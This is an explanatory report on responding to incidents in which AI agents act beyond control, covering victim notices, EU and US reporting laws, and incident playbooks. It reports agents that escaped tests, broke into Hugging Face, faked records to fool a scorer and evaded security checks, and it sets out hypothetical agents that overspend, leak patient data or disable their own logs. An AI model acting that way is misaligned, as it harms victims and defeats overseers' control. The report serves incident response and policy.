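OpenAI quickly followed up on its promise of new rules. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. Public reports should help other developers, but the moderator of a small wiki may never read them, so still needs a direct message.

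### Parnes's criticism of the guidance

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating break-ins to cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in organisations preparing to be victims. The criticism still has some force, because the ten practices are all jobs for operators and, being voluntary, give a victim no right to a notice, evidence or payment.

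The best argument for starting with operators is that only the operator can reliably stop its agent, and it may be the only one that knows who was affected. Victims can already use general guidance such as SP 800-61, and a mostly ordinary plan worked for Hugging Face in July. The agencies also included a practice for affected parties.

That reply is convincing when the operator knows what its agent did and is willing to tell people. It is weaker for the wiki, where OpenAI seems to have known and kept quiet. The wiki's moderators were volunteers, who are unlikely to have had a security team or an incident response plan. A short companion guide for victims would partly help by explaining how to recognise an agent's activity, which records to save and how to reach the company that may be running it. If the operator decides not to tell victims, only a legal duty to tell them would help much.

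### Checking a notice and recovering costs

A scammer could send a message that says an AI agent has entered your network and asks you to sign in to see the details. The recipient of such a notice should therefore ignore any links and phone numbers in it, find the operator's number independently and ask for the security team. Accurate details about the break-in don't prove that the sender is the operator, because any intruder would know them too. Operators can make checking easier by listing a reference number for each notice on their website, and they should never ask for a password. In the meantime, the recipient can save its logs and change the credentials the notice mentions, which is worthwhile even if the notice is fake.

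The recipient should then ask the operator in writing to preserve all records of the agent's activity before they are routinely deleted. The recipient needs the records of actions that touched its systems, copies of any data taken, and written confirmation when the operator has deleted its own copies of that data. The model's reasoning may show what the agent was looking for and whether it planned to return. The wiki researchers had only the agents' public posts, and they say they would probably learn much more about the agents' motives from the reasoning. Operators have good reasons to remove other victims' data from what they hand over. If the two sides disagree about how much to remove, an independent specialist could read the full record and check that nothing relevant is missing.

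Victims have little bargaining power. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that outside investigators' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". A victim without a lawyer or a public profile is probably in an even weaker position, which is one reason to include the evidence stage in the operator's plan.

Compensation is likely to be harder to get than evidence. A supplier can rely on its contract, and a business may have insurance that covers its clean-up costs. A victim with neither would usually have to show that the operator was careless and that this caused the loss. In many countries, courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. For a volunteer who spent a week deleting pages, a lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover.

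A simple claims scheme would suit small losses better. The operator could promise, without admitting fault, to pay documented clean-up costs up to, say, $10,000, with an hourly rate for volunteers' time. Victims who accept the money should still be able to claim more if they later discover further damage. The operator would need its insurer's agreement in advance. Victims should record their hours and expenses from the first day, because these are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

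### When the harm stays inside the organisation

If staff restore the 60 bank details before the payment run, no supplier loses money and the company doesn't need to send suppliers a warning. When it phones a few of them to confirm their details, it should explain why it is calling. The company should also tell customers and suppliers about any delay they will notice. If invoices will take an extra week because clerks are processing them by hand, it should say so and give a date. It shouldn't blame "technical maintenance", because people who later learn the real reason may not believe its next notice. People whose personal data the agent exposed may have a legal right to be told, even if the data never left the company.

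Staff need to know sooner and in more detail. On the same day, everyone who works with the agent should hear that it is off, which of its recent work they shouldn't rely on, and who is doing its job. They should keep their messages and files, and they shouldn't ask another agent to finish its tasks. Telling staff early that nobody is in trouble for giving the agent an ordinary instruction also helps, because otherwise a manager who typed "clean up the supplier list" may delete the message that explains what happened.

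Employees may also know about earlier signs that never reached the security team, so the announcement should tell them where to report these. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* covers any good-faith concern that its models could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about unsafe model behaviour. It also defines retaliation. If the employees' claims about the wiki are true, a written policy wasn't enough to make them feel free to speak. A company can ask staff to leave public statements to its press officers, but it should say that they can still go to directors or the authorities.

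## Reporting to authorities

The company whose accounts agent split an $18,000 invoice in two probably doesn't have to report it to any authority. The agent exposed no personal data, interrupted no essential service and injured no one, and harms like these trigger most reporting laws. The duty to report rarely depends on whether an attacker, an employee or an AI agent caused the harm. An operator can therefore work out most of its duties in advance by asking what harm each agent could cause and which laws cover its kind of organisation.

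### What was harmed and who ran the agent

Data protection law applies to almost every organisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides how to use personal data must report breaches of it, including accidental loss, alteration or disclosure. If an EU company's AI agent emails a stranger a supplier list that names the suppliers' staff, the company may have 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

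Other duties depend on the operator's sector. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. Meghnagi and colleagues note that both may already require a report when an AI incident affects essential services or IT systems. CIRCIA, a US law, will require similar reports for critical infrastructure once its rules are final.

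The EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York put most of their reporting duties on companies that make AI. Under the AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer". The provider may be the model's developer or a software firm that built an agent on somebody else's model. An operator that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

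When an agent breaks into another organisation, the GDPR and NIS2 reporting duties usually fall on the victim, because they apply to whoever is responsible for the data or the service. The time limit for reporting generally starts when the victim becomes aware of the breach, so a warning from the agent's operator can start it.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
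|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
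| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | The organisation providing the service | National incident response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Applies through national laws, which differ |
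| DORA | A major IT incident | The financial firm | Its financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the update | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Whoever decides how the data is used | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible; "without undue delay" for the people affected | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
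| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Developer of a frontier model | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 |
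| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Organisations in critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force |

Two of these rows could change soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to lengthen the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, limit it to breaches likely to cause a high risk, and let organisations file under several laws through one portal. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment that became law in July 2026, so operators should check its progress before relying on the 72-hour deadline. The final rule for CIRCIA was still under White House review on 10 November.

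A few reporting rules do depend on the cause of an incident. Under DORA's classification rules, malicious access to a critical service can be enough to make an incident major if data could be lost. If an agent gets the same access with no malice behind it, the incident would have to meet at least two other thresholds to count as major, such as the number of clients affected or the cost. A bank that hasn't found the cause yet should probably assume malice when classifying the incident, because it can reclassify it later.

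### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

Article 73 requires providers to report incidents with high-risk AI systems. It follows the general start date of 2 August 2026, which is unchanged in the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. On the most natural reading, providers already have a duty to report, but no system officially counts as high-risk yet.

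The Act covers a system that was on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier might therefore bring an old agent under the Act by replacing its model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* includes two provisions that affect the response itself. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It also may not alter the system during an investigation, in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, before telling the authorities. Suspending an agent and copying its logs should be fine. Rewriting its instructions to see whether the problem goes away might not be.

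Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the largest and most capable models, already have a duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code as requiring a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

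According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission stated when it published its reporting template for these models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives some reassurance to lawyers who worry that a report looks like a confession, but a victim could still try to use the facts in a lawsuit.

### A hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose a large hospital in the EU uses an agent to fill gaps in its clinic schedules. The agent runs on a rented model and is authorized to move appointments and text patients. One Monday evening in December 2026, its calendar tool fails. The agent copies the records of 2,300 patients, including the reasons for their visits, into an online spreadsheet that anyone with the link can open. It then uses the spreadsheet to rearrange 400 appointments.

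At 07:30 on Tuesday, patients arrive for appointments that the agent has moved. At 08:10 the duty analyst discovers this and suspends the agent. At 09:00 the hospital cancels the morning's outpatient clinics. The analyst finds the spreadsheet at 14:00 and closes the link.

| Duty | When the clock starts | Deadlines | Facts still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 09:00 Tuesday, when the hospital knows the disruption is severe | Early warning by 09:00 Wednesday; notification by 09:00 Friday; final report a month after the notification | Whether anyone acted maliciously; how long the clinics will be disrupted |
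| GDPR, authority | 14:00 Tuesday for the spreadsheet, but arguably 08:10 for the altered appointments | 14:00 Friday, or 08:10 Friday on the cautious reading | Whether anyone opened the link; which records they saw |
| GDPR, patients | When the hospital concludes that the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | Whose records were the most sensitive |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No clock in December 2026 | None | Whether the agent will count as high-risk from 2027 |
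| AI Act, Article 55 | When the model's developer learns of a serious incident | Up to 15 days if the developer signed the code | Whether the model contributed; whether the harm qualifies |

The GDPR deadline is the easiest to get wrong. Altering personal data without authorisation can also be a breach, so the deadline may run from when the analyst learned of the altered appointments. That was almost six hours before the analyst found the spreadsheet, which is when most people would start counting. The hospital can avoid a dispute over the start time by counting every deadline from 07:30, when the first patients complained. It would then have 90 minutes less for the NIS2 warning and six and a half hours less for the GDPR report.

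The NIS2 early warning has to state, where applicable, whether the hospital suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The hospital may not know on Wednesday morning whether an attacker planted instructions in a referral letter or the agent just looked for another way to finish its task. It can write that it has found no sign of an attacker but hasn't ruled one out, and update this on Friday.

The hospital's GDPR duties could depend heavily on the spreadsheet service's access log. If the log reliably shows that nobody opened the link, the hospital may be able to argue that a risk to patients is unlikely, and would then only have to keep an internal record. If the log is missing, the hospital should report the breach, because the file contains health data. It should also tell patients quickly if strangers may have read their reasons for attending.

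A missed appointment can also be more serious than it first appears. Staff should review the 400 patients in order of medical urgency on Tuesday, mainly to protect them, but also because a death or serious injury would trigger other duties.

Now suppose the same thing happens in January 2028. An ordinary scheduling agent probably still wouldn't be high-risk, but one that ranked emergency patients probably would be. In the second case, the hospital would have to inform the provider immediately, and the provider would normally have up to 15 days to report, or 10 if a patient died. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under draft guidance in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the hospital takes on the provider's reporting obligations if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The hospital therefore also has a legal reason to have the supplier's emergency number.

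If the agent were part of a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because medical devices have their own reporting rules. DORA wouldn't apply to the hospital in either year, but it could apply to an insurer using the same supplier's agent.

The hospital can handle these reports with one shared timeline and a separate form for each authority. The timeline should record when staff first noticed each effect, when they confirmed it and who decided that it was reportable. If two forms give different times for the same event, both regulators will ask the hospital to explain the difference.

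### Events that no duty clearly covers

An agent can do something seriously wrong without triggering any of these laws. If the accounts agent switches off its own activity log and does nothing else, it has caused a control incident, but there may be no harm to report. It is also hard to say which legal category applies to OpenAI's agents filling a German wiki with thousands of posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the voluntary code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki suffered measurable harm of that kind.

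The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident anyway. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report arrived, and neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

Reporting near-misses is mostly voluntary. NIS2 lets organisations report them but doesn't require it. CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident leaves out events that threatened a system without compromising it. If a permission error stops an agent from deleting a hospital's backups, the hospital can learn a lot from the attempt, but a regulator will probably never hear about it.

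The US state laws are also narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

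In July, Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI might not have been required to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition, but they didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked records to fool an automated scorer, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also evaded automated security checks at both companies. Deception is therefore easier to argue now. The increased risk of catastrophe is still difficult to show because the agents hurt nobody and pursued a narrow aim, although OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which would help a regulator make the case.

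Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would base reporting on how much an event could teach the government or the public about risk, and would include unreleased models. Even where they apply, the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

Under a wider duty, with thousands of agents in use, regulators could receive more near-miss reports than they could read, and developers might look less hard for problems they would have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting companies combine and anonymise minor events in periodic reports, and by requiring only a brief notice while an urgent incident is under way. That seems workable, but any incident that reaches an outsider's systems should probably still require its own report, even if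 no one can prove harm, because the outsider can't wait for a periodic report.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an OpenAI research model that was never meant for release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in is therefore likely to fall outside the Act's reporting rules.

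MLex (2026) reports several objections to this reading. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts acting in the real world. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes agents that leave a test meant to be closed.

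The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident individually, and that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal uses of a model only if they aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that a benchmark test provides nothing to customers, but the Commission could respond that agents which downloaded a user's private file affected somebody's rights.

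A simpler argument is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, so OpenAI can't easily describe testing it as pre-release research. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack used that model, so OpenAI might argue that they didn't cause the incident, but the Act also covers serious incidents that a system indirectly leads to. Whether the same argument works against Anthropic depends on which of its models were on the market when they broke into other organisations.

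On balance, the case for the exemption is stronger for the unreleased model and weak for the released one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation soon and says deciding case by case doesn't give companies legal certainty. He thinks the law needs updating if the exemption covers agents that escape.

The safest course for a developer planning a test is to prepare an incident report as if the AI Act applied. Even if the exemption applies, it covers only that Act, so a victim may still have to report under GDPR or NIS2 and will need the developer's records to do so.

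### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, and the Commission was working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on the incidents.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month that the Office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include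 whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in early December it had not opened a formal investigation or made a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic.

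Formal proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, seems to have understated these powers when he told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can impose and that it can't keep a model off the European market. His doubt that a restriction would achieve much while the model remained available online is more plausible.

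People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The question would then be whether OpenAI and Anthropic should have foreseen the break-ins, rather than whether they reported them in time. The Commission could also act on an incident this way even if the reporting duty did not apply, though the companies could raise the research exemption against this charge too.

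### Notice to the US government

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists notifying the government as one of its ten practices, separate from informing affected parties and the public. The guidance is voluntary, but it can lead operators to report loss-of-control incidents that no reporting law covers.

Only federal civilian agencies are currently required to report to CISA, although other organisations may have duties to different regulators (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Anyone can report voluntarily through CISA's online portal, and a federal programme can protect the information from public disclosure.

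CISA released a new version of its form on 9 November. Operators use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and the form describes what happened using a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. An operator whose own agent misbehaved will have trouble choosing. "Insider threat" is probably the closest match for an agent using valid credentials, but it suggests a disloyal employee. The operator should begin any written description by stating that an AI agent acted and, if true, that the operator has found no person directing it. Otherwise, CISA may count the incident as a human attack.

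CIRCIA would make reporting compulsory for many more organisations, 316,000 by an estimate cited in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The draft rule covers organisations in 16 sectors that exceed a size threshold, and certain others, such as hospitals, that don't have to exceed it. They would have to keep logs, technical evidence and communications about a reported incident for two years. If an AI agent was involved, these records should include its prompts and tool calls, which many operators delete much sooner.

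The law would shield reports from freedom of information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. But Frank Balonis, a security executive quoted by Poireault, points out that this protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or answers that the government obtains by subpoena. CISA has missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the rule and two later targets, so a US hospital can't count on a particular start date. The hospital can already set its own 72-hour limit for voluntary reports and test whether its staff can meet it.

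A bare statement that an agent malfunctioned won't be much use to any authority. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public accounts of July had left open, which would make a good outline for a notice. They include how the operator detected the incident, how long it took to stop the harm, whether similar events had happened before, whether any harm continues, and what will change before the agent runs again. Regnier said of OpenAI's report on the wiki that such reports have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company intends to take.

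## Writing and rehearsing a playbook

Reporting deadlines, contact lists and stop controls belong in a playbook because they are only useful if the person on duty can find them, even in the middle of the night. CoSAI's October 2025 framework includes six sample playbooks, but operators have to write their own for control incidents.

### The CoSAI framework and its samples

CoSAI recommends that every playbook cover the type of incident, how to detect it, judge its severity, contain it and recover from it, and what to tell people. The communication section should include message templates that managers have already approved.

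The samples use CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format from the standards body OASIS. A CACAO playbook is a text file that software can read and partly carry out. It has a start step, an end step and, between them, actions that run a command or tell a person what to do. Other steps can branch on a condition, repeat actions, run several actions at once or call another playbook. An organisation can digitally sign the file so that recipients can check that nobody has changed it.

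CACAO has eight types of playbook. Detection and investigation playbooks establish what is happening, mitigation playbooks limit the harm, and remediation playbooks restore the affected systems. Prevention playbooks fix weaknesses before an incident, and notification playbooks send warnings. Attack playbooks guide tests of an organisation's own defences, and engagement playbooks use decoys to mislead intruders.

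Five of CoSAI's six samples address attacks on AI:

- poisoned training data
- prompt injection
- false reasoning that an attacker gets an agent to store in its memory
- misleading tags on the items that an AI system searches
- hidden triggers in an agent's memory or document store

The sixth covers an ordinary cloud break-in, like the one that exposed the data of 106 million people at the bank Capital One in 2019.

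CoSAI lists "Rogue Agentic AI" as a type of incident, but the library has no playbook for it. The sample playbook for prompt injection shows why an operator can't simply borrow another one. Its first step is to scan the agent's inputs for known malicious instructions. If responders find any in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. If there are none, the playbook ends, so an agent that was overspending without an attacker would keep overspending.

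The samples also need fixing. Five of them use a playbook type and a step type that are missing from CoSAI's own lists, so software that follows the standard strictly would probably reject them. None sets a time limit or includes a test before an agent resumes.

### A separate plan or an annex

An organisation can write a separate plan for AI incidents or add an annex to its existing cyber plan. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), who heads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, argues for an annex. Hengesbaugh says a standalone process would burden and confuse a large company because AI incidents often overlap with cyber, privacy and intellectual property incidents. An annex also lets the company use the same leaders and way of calling in outside help.

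The overlap is the strongest argument. With two plans, responders who don't yet know the cause would have to guess which one to open.

The best argument for a separate plan is that an existing one can fail unnoticed, as happened when OpenAI restarted its tests in July. Meghnagi and colleagues say AI systems "Don't Behave Like Anything Else". Some AI failures, such as bias in a hiring tool, may also never reach the security team, so that team's plan could miss them.

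In *Preparing IR for AI Incidents*, a set of slides for security staff, Johansen takes a position in between. Johansen would rework existing processes but thinks AI incidents may need a different escalation path, and warns that flowcharts that pass work from team to team are becoming a hindrance.

An annex seems better than a separate document for most operators, provided it has its own triggers, stop authority and conditions for restarting an agent. A separate document doesn't guarantee any of these, and OpenAI already had one in July. A developer or evaluator that runs thousands of experimental agents may need a separate plan because it has many more kinds of odd behaviour to sort, but its security team should still use the same first page.

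### A playbook for a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that orders parts and pays suppliers. The agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time, and the purchasing manager approves anything larger. This limit is only in the agent's instructions, so the payment software accepts larger payments from the agent's account. On Saturday night, 480 invoices over the limit, averaging $9,000 each, are waiting for approval. At 02:00 on Sunday, the agent starts paying them, one a minute, using its normal credentials.

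Every third payment is an instant transfer, which the company can't cancel. The payment software collects the rest and sends them to the bank every hour, on the hour. The 02:00 batch has just gone, so the company has until 03:00 to stop the next one. The company has no night staff and pays an outside security firm to answer alerts.

The playbook starts when the agent's account makes a payment above $5,000 that has no approval number. It also starts if the agent's payments to one supplier pass $5,000 in a week, or if a supplier or the bank reports an unexpected payment. The times below are deadlines for completing each step.

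| Time | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01 | The alert rings the duty analyst's phone. If nobody answers by 02:06, it rings the backup analyst. | Monitoring software |
| 02:06 | Suspend the agent and withdraw its credentials. Record the cause as unknown. | Duty analyst |
| 02:08 | Hold the 03:00 batch and turn off any jobs the agent scheduled. | Duty analyst |
| 02:10 | Check for payments made after the stop (decision 1). Call the security lead. | Duty analyst |
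| 02:15 | Take command. Open a call on a line the agent can't reach. Bring in the purchasing manager and finance director. | Security lead |
| 02:20 | Ask the bank to recall the instant transfers. | Finance director |
| 02:30 | Cut the agent's network access except for its logs, copy its memory and temporary files, then end its processes. Suspend scheduled deletion of records. | Duty analyst |
| 02:40 | List other agents with the same model, credentials or invoices (decision 2). | Security lead |
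| 02:50 | Go through the held batch (decision 3). | Purchasing manager |
| 03:00 | Send a written update with the number and value of payments, what staff have cancelled, what is still unknown, and when the next update will come. | Security lead |

Everyone in the table has a deputy. The separate communication line matters because an agent that handles purchasing can probably read company email. *One breach, please, and make no mistakes* (Kramarz, 2026) also recommends a separate line, because an attack may affect the usual channels.

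Each decision has a default, so that a person who is unsure doesn't have to wait for more information.

| Decision | If yes | If no | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the agent made any payment since the stop? | Ask the bank to block all outgoing payments, and look for sub-agents and other credentials | Leave the bank account open | Treat as yes |
| 2. Could another agent do the same? | Suspend every agent that could and can also spend money | Leave the others running | Suspend those that can spend money until Monday |
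| 3. Does the company owe this payment, and has a person approved it? | Release it | Cancel it | Hold it until Monday at 09:00 |

If everything goes to plan, the agent makes six payments, worth $54,000. Two are instant transfers, and staff cancel the other four. The next table shows what happens if something goes differently. In every row except the second, staff hold the next batch as soon as the agent stops.

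| What happens | Agent stops | Payments | Total | Too late to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst follows the playbook | 02:06 | 6 | $54,000 | $18,000 |
| The analyst forgets to hold the batch | 02:06 | 6 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| The first analyst doesn't answer | 02:11 | 11 | $99,000 | $27,000 |
| The analyst investigates for half an hour first | 02:36 | 36 | $324,000 | $108,000 |
| The analyst waits an hour for permission | 03:06 | 66 | $594,000 | $558,000 |
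| Nobody sees the alert | 10:00, when the invoices run out | 480 | $4,320,000 | $4,320,000 |

Before 03:00, each minute of delay makes about $3,000 unrecoverable. When the batch is sent at 03:00, another $360,000 becomes unrecoverable. An analyst who reaches the controls at 02:59 should therefore hold the batch before stopping the agent.

The company owes most of this money anyway, so most of it isn't lost. If the purchasing manager normally rejects one invoice in ten, about $1,800 is in dispute when the playbook works and about $432,000 when nobody sees the alert. Paying $4.3 million early could also leave the company unable to pay wages.

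The company could improve on the best outcome in the table by letting software suspend the agent after the first payment. That would leave one payment of about $9,000, which staff could still cancel. A false alarm at that hour would do little harm, since few orders are urgent on a Sunday night.

After the first hour, the playbook assigns these notices:

- The finance director emails the two suppliers that received instant transfers on Sunday, and phones them on Monday if the company doesn't owe the money.
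- The security lead asks the model's supplier on Sunday to preserve its records of the agent's session.
- The legal lead checks the insurance policy and any reporting deadlines by noon on Sunday, counting from 02:00.
- The purchasing manager tells staff before work on Monday that the agent is off and who is placing orders, and warns any supplier whose payment will be late.

The security lead can close the incident when all of these are true:

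1. Staff have matched every payment since 02:00 against the bank's own records, and have cancelled, recovered, accepted or written off each one above the limit.
2. The agent's old credentials fail, and a search has found no sub-agents or scheduled jobs.
3. Investigators have recorded the cause, or have recorded that they couldn't find it.
4. The payment software itself refuses any payment above $5,000 from an agent's account without an approval number, and a scripted payment of $5,001 has failed and raised an alert.
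5. Everyone on the notice list has had a final update.

The fourth condition is the most important, because that limit would have reduced the night's events to a near-miss. Restarting the agent is a separate decision with its own tests, and the company can close the incident without ever restarting it. CoSAI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks.

### Tabletop exercises and live stop tests

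The people named in the plan can first rehearse it in an hour-long meeting that Johansen calls a premortem. They assume that an incident has already happened and list the ways the plan failed. They then rank the failures by likely impact and fix them.

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through an invented incident while a facilitator hands out new information in prepared messages, called injects. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) explains that these exercises train communication and coordination rather than technical skills. A tabletop can reveal, for example, that two managers each expect the other to call the bank. Nobody presses the stop control during the exercise, so it doesn't test whether the control works.

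A live stop test can show that. The duty analyst suspends a running agent with the real control while someone else watches for anything that continues. It's best to start with a test copy, then move to the live agent at a quiet time, after checking that an interruption won't harm any task. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, and separate technical drills in which staff practise containment and measure response times.

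In-Q-Tel's exercise is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In the scenario that Brennen presents, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario is good practice in deciding whether to keep relying on a doubtful system, but it gives less practice in stopping one, because the detector only assesses videos and doesn't act on the results.

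Exercises can also test the playbook itself. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises from 2024. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

Vykopal and colleagues found that most published exercises follow a fixed sequence of events. For the purchasing agent, it would be better if the team's choices changed what happened next. The facilitator can add $9,000 to a total on the wall for every minute until somebody stops the agent, and announce at 03:00 that the batch has gone unless somebody has held it. These injects would make the exercise harder:

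| Inject | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Two payments appear after the analyst has suspended the agent | Whether the team checks the stop and knows what else has access |
| The purchasing manager says, "I told it on Friday to clear the backlog" | Whether the team keeps the agent off while the cause is in doubt |
| One of the paid invoices contains hidden instructions | Whether the team also starts looking for an attacker |
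| The agent emails staff to say that it has reversed the payments | Whether anyone checks with the bank |
| The bank will only speak to the finance director, who is on a flight | Whether the deputy really has the same authority |
| The approvals turn out to exist, in the wrong field | Whether the team restarts the agent properly and avoids blaming the analyst |

The most useful measurements are the times from the first bad payment to the analyst's phone ringing, from the phone ringing to the stop, and from the stop to the agent's last action. The team should measure the third in a live test, because in a tabletop exercise the facilitator makes it up. The team should also record how much money went out, which of the agent's credentials were missing from the list, how long it took to reach each person, and any errors in the first written update.

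The messages people send during an exercise are also worth saving. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 teams in exercises of about 90 minutes. A statistical model using both the teams' emails and their action logs ranked a completed task above an uncompleted one about 80% of the time. Teams also did somewhat better when their emails matched the kind of thinking a task required, although this explained only a small part of the difference. If the bank asks whether to block the whole account, for example, replying "thanks, noted" doesn't give it the decision it needs.

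### How many organisations have and test a plan

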